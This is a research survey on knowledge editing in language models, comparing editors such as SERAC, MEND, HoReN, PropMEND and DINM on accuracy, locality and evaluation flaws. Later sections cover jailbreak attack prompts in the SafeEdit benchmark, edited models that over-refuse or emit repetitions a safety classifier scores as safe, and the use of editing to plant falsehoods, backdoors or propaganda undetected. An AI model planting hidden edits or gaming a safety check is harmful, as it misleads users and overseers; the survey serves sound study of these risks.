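| ConvSent | 0.494 (2.149) | – | 0.506 (0) | 0.991 (0) |

Lookup did almost as well as SERAC on QA, so this test gives little reason to train two extra networks. On QA-hard, lookup fell to 0.515 because it can only repeat a stored answer, and a true/false question needs a different one. MEND did no better and changed a quarter of the near-miss answers. On fact-checking, every editor except SERAC was close to chance, but SERAC also had the highest drawdown.

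The retrieve-and-prompt method uses the same classifier as SERAC, so the performance gap between them comes from SERAC's counterfactual model. The gap is probably due as much to the base models of the time, which were poor at using facts in a prompt, as to SERAC's design.

SERAC also handled larger batches better. Mitchell and colleagues trained editors on batches of 1 or 10 edits and tested them on up to 75 QA edits. SERAC's performance hardly changed, while MEND's drawdown exceeded its edit success at 75 edits. Adding edits one at a time gives SERAC the same memory as adding them together, so sequential editing does no extra damage. This also means that when a fact changes twice, nothing in the design favours the newer edit, so someone has to delete the old one.

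One trained SERAC editor also worked on T5 models of several sizes, with edit success above 0.92 and drawdown below 0.03 on QA-hard for all of them. MEND would need a new editor for each model. A stored edit takes about 3 KB, so 10,000 edits would take roughly 30 MB. SERAC's two extra networks need much more memory than the edits. They raised the total from 2.96 to 3.47 GB on QA, and from 0.44 to 1.18 GB on fact-checking, where the base model was small.

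In the vaccine example of a ConvSent edit, BlenderBot's replies about vaccines were mostly hostile before editing, including "i think they're bad. i don't trust them". After the edit "Topic: vaccines. Sentiment: positive", all ten sampled replies were broadly favourable, although vaccines had not been among the editor's training topics. One began, "they're great! i've been vaccinated since i was a little girl". The edit changed the sentiment of the replies without giving the chatbot any facts about vaccines, and one reply called them a good thing before adding "i don't agree with them".

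### Where SERAC goes wrong

Most of SERAC's errors come from the scope classifier. On QA-hard, the classifier was right for 98.5% of easy in-scope questions but only 85.5% of hard ones, whereas the counterfactual model answered 98.7% of the hard ones correctly when given the right edit. In fact-checking, the classifier was right for only 70.6% of hard out-of-scope claims and wrongly applied an edit to the rest. Wrongly applying an edit usually produces a wrong answer, since the counterfactual model answered only 4.2% of QA-hard's near-miss questions, which fall just outside an edit's scope, correctly.

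SERAC's classifier works better when it processes the edit and the input together. For fact-checking, switching from separate vectors to cross-attention cut drawdown from 0.247 to 0.074. A single vector may not preserve the difference between 105,000 deaths and 111,000. A larger classifier made little difference.

Common tests can hide this weakness. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, took 1,689 questions from three editing datasets and tried every available action on each, including ignoring the memory. Ignoring it was never the only correct choice, so a system that always used a stored edit scored as well as one with a perfect classifier. When Singh removed the relevant edit for half the questions, ignoring the memory became the only correct choice for 52 of them. These results concern questions about edited facts. Editing tests usually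 measure locality with separate questions, and QA-hard includes near misses, so it is possible to measure how well the classifier rejects edits, but a high edit success score gives no evidence of this ability.

The memory also grows with every edit. Mitchell and colleagues suggested periodically training a copy of the base model to imitate the whole system and then emptying the memory, but that would put the edits back into the weights. An edit stored in memory is easy to delete, because removing its entry removes it completely. Singh warns that anyone with access to the memory can plant false answers just as easily, so it needs the same protection as the weights.

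The counterfactual model is usually much smaller than the base model, so its longer answers tend to be less fluent. It also answers only when the classifier finds a relevant edit. If the classifier misses one, the user gets the old answer because the base model hasn't changed.

*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) removed the counterfactual model. Its system, LightEdit, also has a memory and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5, but it puts the selected facts in the prompt and has the base model answer. Because the base model can still give the old answer, LightEdit lowers the probability of that answer's first token. On zsRE, it gave the new answer to 94.83% of rephrased questions and left 99.66% of unrelated answers unchanged. These results are much better than those of retrieve-and-prompt in 2022, though the base models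 and tests differ.

### Later tests

SERAC kept its high scores on larger models when the test questions were simple. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested it with GPT-J on zsRE and measured 89.96% success on rephrased questions and 99.90% locality. SERAC also handled batches of up to 100 edits. Training it took over 36 hours on three GPUs, while MEND took over 7 hours.

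SERAC correctly answered only 5.53% of questions that depended on the new fact. For example, if an edit changes the university someone attended to Michigan, the model should also change the city where that person lived as a student to Ann Arbor. SERAC got 17.79% right when the question used another name for the subject and 1.30% when it reversed the relation. The university edit doesn't mention Ann Arbor, so the small counterfactual model has to supply the city from its own weights. SERAC had done well on the implied questions in QA-hard, where the edit itself contained the information needed to answer. Yao and colleagues blamed the low scores on both the classifier and the limited ability of the counterfactual model.

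Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) retested SERAC on newer models in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*. They trained SERAC and MEND on UniEdit, a dataset covering 25 subject areas, then tested both on UniEdit and three other datasets. In a second run, they added 512 training examples from each of the other three datasets. The table shows generality, as a percentage, on Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. The scoring is lenient because a token of the new answer counts as correct if it is among the model's top five predictions.

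| Editor | UniEdit | zsRE | CounterFact (false facts) | MQuAKE (multi-step questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.70 | 38.03 | 2.30 | 25.01 |
| MEND | 71.23 | 96.30 | 45.35 | 38.44 |
| MEND, extra examples | 72.18 | 96.86 | 65.16 | 73.24 |
| SERAC | 81.79 | 89.87 | 41.63 | 14.65 |
| SERAC, extra examples | 83.82 | 97.47 | 76.00 | 46.79 |

Without the extra examples, SERAC did worse on multi-step questions than the unedited model. Adding a few hundred helped a great deal, so some of the failure came from unfamiliar kinds of question. But SERAC still trailed MEND by 26 points on MQuAKE. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small counterfactual model and to the fact that SERAC retrieves only one edit at a time, so it can't combine several. SERAC's locality on UniEdit was lower than MEND's, at 83.50% against 95.44%. Even though the weights stay unchanged, answers to unrelated questions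 can still change if the classifier sends those questions to the wrong model.

### A memory for 50,000 edits

*HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) moves the memory inside the network. It leaves the original weights fixed and attaches a list of key-value pairs to one layer. Each key is a vector computed from the edited prompt at that layer, and its value is a vector that steers the model toward the new answer. HoReN finds each value by gradient descent when the edit arrives, so unlike SERAC it needs no advance training on example edits.

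For a new prompt, HoReN computes a vector $q$ in the same way and scales it to length 1, as it does the keys $k_i$. It then moves $q$ slightly toward the keys it most resembles:

$$q'=\mathrm{norm}\Big(0.9\,q+0.1\,\mathrm{norm}\big(\textstyle\sum_i p_i k_i\big)\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{20\,q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{20\,q\cdot k_j}}.$$

If $q'$ is close enough to its nearest key, HoReN adds the stored value to the layer's output. Otherwise the model runs unchanged. A rephrased question usually resembles one key much more than the others, so the step brings it closer to that key. An unrelated question resembles all the keys about equally, so the step barely moves it.

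With 1,000 zsRE edits on Llama-3.1-8B, generality was 0.07 when matching used raw distance, 0.33 after scaling the vectors and 0.93 with the extra step. Repeating the step eight or more times cut locality to about 0.07, because unrelated questions also ended up at a stored key.

After 50,000 sequential zsRE edits, HoReN's success on the edited questions was still above 0.99 and its generality above 0.91, but its locality had fallen from 1.00 to 0.89. This is the longest run of any memory-based editor described here, but zsRE suits HoReN because the dataset's unrelated questions are very different from the edited ones. On WikiBigEdit, where the unrelated questions share subjects with the edits, locality was only 0.631 after 3,000 edits. On GPT-OSS-20B, where HoReN had to use an attention layer, generality was 0.66 after 10,000 zsRE edits.

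The scoring also cuts each answer to the length of the correct one. Fang and colleagues didn't include SERAC in their comparison. HoReN's memory has the same growth problem, adding about 4 million numbers per 1,000 edits, or roughly twice that counting the keys.

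## Do the edits survive realistic tests, and do they make models safer?

Many tests of model editors, including HoReN's, cut each answer to the length of the correct one. This hides errors that a user would see, such as an edited model giving the right answer and then contradicting it.

Teacher forcing hides errors too. In ordinary use, a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones it has already written. Under teacher forcing, the test instead supplies the earlier tokens from the correct answer and checks whether the model predicts the next one. Suppose an edit should produce "Los Angeles", but the model begins with "New". The test marks that word wrong and supplies "Los", and the model easily continues with "Angeles". The edit scores 50%, although a user would have read "New York".

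### Correcting real mistakes

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much these habits inflate scores. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three common question-answering datasets, and edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. Every edit started from the original model.

They then scored the edits in two ways. The usual test counted matching tokens under teacher forcing. In the realistic test, the model received a short instruction before the question and wrote until it stopped by itself, and GPT-4o-mini judged the whole answer.

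Besides MEND and ROME, they tested a careful form of fine-tuning and two editors that keep edits apart from the original weights. GRACE stores edits as key-value pairs at one layer, much as HoReN does. WISE stores edits in a side memory and uses a router to send each question to either that memory or the original weights. The table shows success on the edited QAEdit questions.

| Editor | Llama-2-7b-chat: usual | Llama-2-7b-chat: realistic | Mistral-7b: usual | Mistral-7b: realistic |
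|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.000 | 0.611 | 1.000 | 0.562 |
| MEND | 0.942 | 0.333 | 0.903 | 0.544 |
| ROME | 0.955 | 0.585 | 0.845 | 0.555 |
| GRACE | 0.983 | 0.012 | 0.991 | 0.018 |
| WISE | 0.998 | 0.216 | 0.979 | 0.024 |

The questions themselves account for little of the drop, since average success across all the editors and models fell nearly as far on zsRE (from 0.956 to 0.438) as on QAEdit (from 0.956 to 0.389). In the realistic test, MEND scored almost as well on rephrased questions (0.328 on Llama-2 and 0.516 on Mistral) as on the original ones, whereas ROME lost 12 to 17 points. MEND's training on rephrasings seems to have worked, but too many of its edits failed even on the original questions.

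To find the cause of the drop, Yang and colleagues changed the test one step at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8b. Each row below keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Add an instruction before the question | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
| Let the model write its own answer | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
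| Have a judge mark it right or wrong | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| Stop cutting the answer short | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

A single line of instruction broke more than half of GRACE's edits. For fine-tuning and ROME, the largest loss came at the last step, when the judge graded the model's full answer. Some of those answers became wrong or irrelevant after the first few words, but others kept repeating the right name, which the judge was told to mark as an error. So part of the loss comes from models that give the new fact and then fail to stop, which is a real fault but perhaps easier to fix than a missing fact. MEND was left out of this breakdown because its code didn't support Llama-3-8b, so the experiment doesn't show which step hurt it most.

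Results were much worse after 1,000 edits in a row. Average success in the realistic test was 9.3% across all six methods, which included MEMIT. Yang and colleagues say this average excludes fine-tuning, but their individual results average 9.3% only when fine-tuning is included. Without it, the average is about 2.8%. Fine-tuning averaged 40.5%, but it preserved only 0.4% to 20.4% of unrelated answers, depending on the model. GRACE preserved all of them but got only about 2% of the edited questions right. MEND scored zero on both measures, as it had in other long sequences of edits. Yang and colleagues didn't test SERAC, whose separate model writes the edited answers, so these figures don't show how well it would do.

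Newer editors still score much lower when the model has to write its own answers. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) made 743 zsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one at a time. AlphaEdit, which limits weight changes to directions that should not disturb other knowledge, scored 88.2% with teacher forcing and 53.8% with free generation. Their own method, GLIME, fine-tunes the model on each new edit together with a few earlier ones, and also trains it to prefer good replies to bad ones on unrelated prompts. It scored 91.5% with teacher forcing and 67.0% with free generation.

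Free generation is hard to score because the test has to recognise a right answer in running text. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) compared MEMIT with three other methods on CounterFact, making 16 edits at a time to GPT-J. MEMIT came first when the test checked only whether the model rated the new answer above the old one, last when it checked the answer token by token, and third when it searched the model's text for the new answer. Searching can also count accidental matches as correct. When prompted for where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, the model wrote about his career, then added that he was born in Rome, and the test accepted "Rome" as the answer.

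### Measuring what an edit leaves alone

Many locality tests check whether the edited model gives the dataset's answer to an unrelated question. This test is valid only if the model gave that answer before the edit. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of zsRE's unrelated questions, and only about 33% of its answers matched the dataset's.

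Teacher forcing hid this gap. The model scored 40.6% on the questions it could answer and 37.6% on those it couldn't. Once a model is given "Massachusetts" as the first word of the answer, it is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

This casts doubt on some of the locality scores for long editing runs. In StableEdit's tests, UltraEdit raised Llama-3-8B's score on unrelated questions by more than 10 points. The score could only rise because the model's predictions on those questions had changed, so the increase isn't evidence of good locality. GLIME's low score of 13.3% on unrelated zsRE questions doesn't necessarily show poor locality either, because GRACE, which preserved every unrelated zsRE answer in Yang and colleagues' tests, scored only 20.3% on the same measure.

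Liu and colleagues recommend measuring how far the edited model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. KnowledgeEditor and MEND already do this during training. This measurement doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and it detects small shifts that a right-or-wrong score would miss.

### Facts that follow from an edit

If an edit makes Keir Starmer the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer to "What year was the prime minister of the UK born?" This is called propagation. MEND's training rewards only rephrasings, so the editor has little reason to learn this. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, kept MEND's design but trained the editor on the implied questions themselves. For each new fact, they took $P$ questions $q_i$ whose answers $a_i$ follow from it, and replaced MEND's loss on rephrasings with

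$$-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p(a_i\mid q_i,\theta').$$

The editor still receives only the new fact when someone makes an edit. PropMEND computes the gradient from every token of a sentence stating the fact, whereas MEND computes it only from the answer to a question. PropMEND also edits more layers, including lower ones.

Liu and colleagues tested PropMEND on RippleEdit, a dataset of edits with questions about their consequences, using a Llama model with 1 billion weights. About half of the questions that should have new answers can be answered by copying a name from the edit. On those, MEND scored 64.5% and PropMEND 75.7%. On the rest, where the answer isn't in the edit, PropMEND scored 22.4%, MEND 8.2% and the unedited model 9.2%. MEND therefore taught the model the new sentence without improving its answers to these questions. Training MEND on RippleEdit with rephrasings left its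 score on them at 8.2%, so PropMEND's gain didn't come from the extra data alone.

Putting the new fact in the prompt also scored 22.4%, and it needs no editor. Both scores may be low partly because RippleEdit's questions are about obscure people. A model that never learned who Starmer's siblings are can't name the prime minister's siblings, even if the edit worked.

To remove this problem, Liu and colleagues wrote a second dataset about well-known things. Each edit is a short invented story, such as one about Adam Jacobson, who was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The model must then name, for example, the currency of the country where Jacobson was born. They used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and first trained it further on facts of this kind.

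When the editor's training had included both the entities (such as countries) and the relations (such as "currency of") being tested, PropMEND scored 64.0%, compared with 63.1% for putting the story in the prompt and 12.3% for MEND. PropMEND's score fell to 34.7% when only the entities were new, 33.3% when only the relations were new, and 17.7% when both were. Putting the story in the prompt still scored 51.9% when both were new, so the model had much of the knowledge it needed.

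Making the editor about 20 times larger and giving it 30,000 training examples instead of 4,000 raised the score on familiar entities and relations to 98.5%. The score on new entities and new relations rose only from 17.7% to 17.8%. The editor seems to learn how to connect new facts to the kinds of knowledge in its training examples, rather than a general way of making new facts usable. All of these tests used single edits and short answers, and in early trials PropMEND tended to make longer answers worse.

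### Making a model refuse

The tests so far concern correction, in which an edit replaces one answer with another. Safety often requires other kinds of edit, such as suppressing a behaviour so that the model stops giving a certain kind of reply, or removing knowledge so that nobody can recover it from the model by any method.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, studied whether editing can suppress harmful replies. Their benchmark, SafeEdit, combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts, texts designed to get around a model's refusals. Each edit uses one question inside one attack prompt, together with a safe reply and an unsafe one. A classifier then judges whether the edited model replies safely to that input and to inputs with a different question, a different attack prompt, or both.

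The table shows the percentage of safe replies. Ext-Sub and DINM are designed for detoxification, which means stopping a model from producing harmful text. Ext-Sub has no score for the edited input because it learns from the whole training set instead of one example.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat: edited input | Llama-2-7B-Chat: new question and attack | Mistral-7B: edited input | Mistral-7B: new question and attack |
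|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.44 | 21.15 | 41.33 | 48.70 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.70 | 38.81 | 69.85 | 51.81 |
| Ext-Sub | – | 46.81 | – | 41.81 |
| MEND | 92.88 | 30.93 | 88.74 | 56.44 |
| DINM | 96.02 | 77.54 | 95.41 | 93.59 |

MEND blocked most of the attacks it was shown, but it raised the rate of safe replies to new attacks by only 8 to 10 points. After a MEND edit, Llama-2 still replied unsafely to more than two-thirds of the new attacks. MEND did little measurable harm to the model's general question answering and summarising.

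DINM carried over much better. It finds the layer where the model's internal vectors for the safe and unsafe replies differ most. It then adjusts one weight matrix in that layer to make the safe reply more likely, with a penalty for changing the response to an ordinary request. DINM also adds an instruction to every query, which itself helps the model refuse, so some of its advantage may not come from the edit.

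A model can also score well on SafeEdit by refusing too much. In *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025), Lu, Zhou and colleagues measured how closely an edited model's replies to harmless prompts resembled the original's, on a scale up to 100. After editing with DINM, the similarity was 66.16 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 13.55 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 3.92 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama-3's score on general knowledge questions fell only from 64.83 to 62.98, so SafeEdit's original measure of side effects missed most of the damage.

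Lu and colleagues' own method, ToxEdit, trains a detector on the model's internal vectors to recognise harmful requests. Those requests go through an edited copy of one weight matrix, and all others go through the original, much as in SERAC. Replies to harmless prompts kept a similarity of about 95 or more on all three models. Without the detector, this fell to 6.71 on Llama-3. Lu and colleagues didn't test MEND.

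Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, found that some edited models replied to harmful requests by repeating one word, such as "Car. Car. Car.", which the safety classifier counted as safe. With one common setting of DINM, unsafe replies almost disappeared, but three of the six models tested wrote almost nothing except repetitions. Only Qwen2-7B showed no noticeable repetition. Gentler edits caused less repetition but left more unsafe replies.

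One of those three models was a Mistral-7B, the family on which DINM had scored best in SafeEdit. Constant repetition doesn't explain that score, because Wang and colleagues found that DINM lowered the variety of word sequences in Mistral's replies only from 5.34 to 4.58. Still, Dong and colleagues' results show that much depends on the choice of settings.

The edits also interfered with each other. Dong and colleagues edited ten unsafe behaviours in turn and checked all ten after each edit. Failures, counting both unsafe replies and repetition, fell steadily only on Llama-2-7B. On Qwen2-7B, the most reliable model until then, results got worse after the eighth edit. Edits made in English gave little protection in other languages, except on Qwen2-7B with DINM. These tests were small, with at most 100 examples, but a developer repairing a public chatbot would need far more than ten edits and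 would have users in many languages. Dong and colleagues left out MEND partly because its editor would have needed a lot of multilingual training data, which would also make it hard to use in practice.

None of these experiments shows that editing removes knowledge. SafeEdit checks whether the reply is safe, but a model that refuses a question may still contain the answer. Wang and colleagues argue, based on the model's internal activity, that DINM changes the weights behind unsafe replies, while ordinary safety training mostly bypasses them. Even if they are right, researchers would still have to try to recover the information to show that it was gone, for example through indirect questions or a little further training. SERAC and ToxEdit can't remove knowledge because they keep the original weights.

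### Repair and misuse

KnowledgeEditor and MEND were meant to let people repair a released model quickly when users found a fault. De Cao and colleagues warned that editing could also be used to plant falsehoods, and the MEND paper warned that a model's maintainers could add backdoors or other hidden behaviours. The SERAC paper raised the risk of propaganda, which does not need false facts, as the paper's vaccine edit showed.

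Current editors are better suited to planting one falsehood than to making a thousand corrections. Success on CounterFact, which tests edits that insert false facts, roughly measures how easily someone could plant one. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, 84% to 88% of ROME's CounterFact edits worked when applied one at a time, and 85% to 94% of unrelated answers stayed the same. A routine check of the model's general knowledge could easily miss such a change. A maintainer needs many corrections to work at the same time, but ROME's success on QAEdit fell to 0.1% after 1,000 edits.

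Learned editors add little to this danger. MEND planted 48% of the falsehoods in Llama-2 and 43% in Mistral, while fine-tuning planted 87% and 73%. Anyone with enough access to the weights to use MEND could also fine-tune the model, without having to train an editor first.
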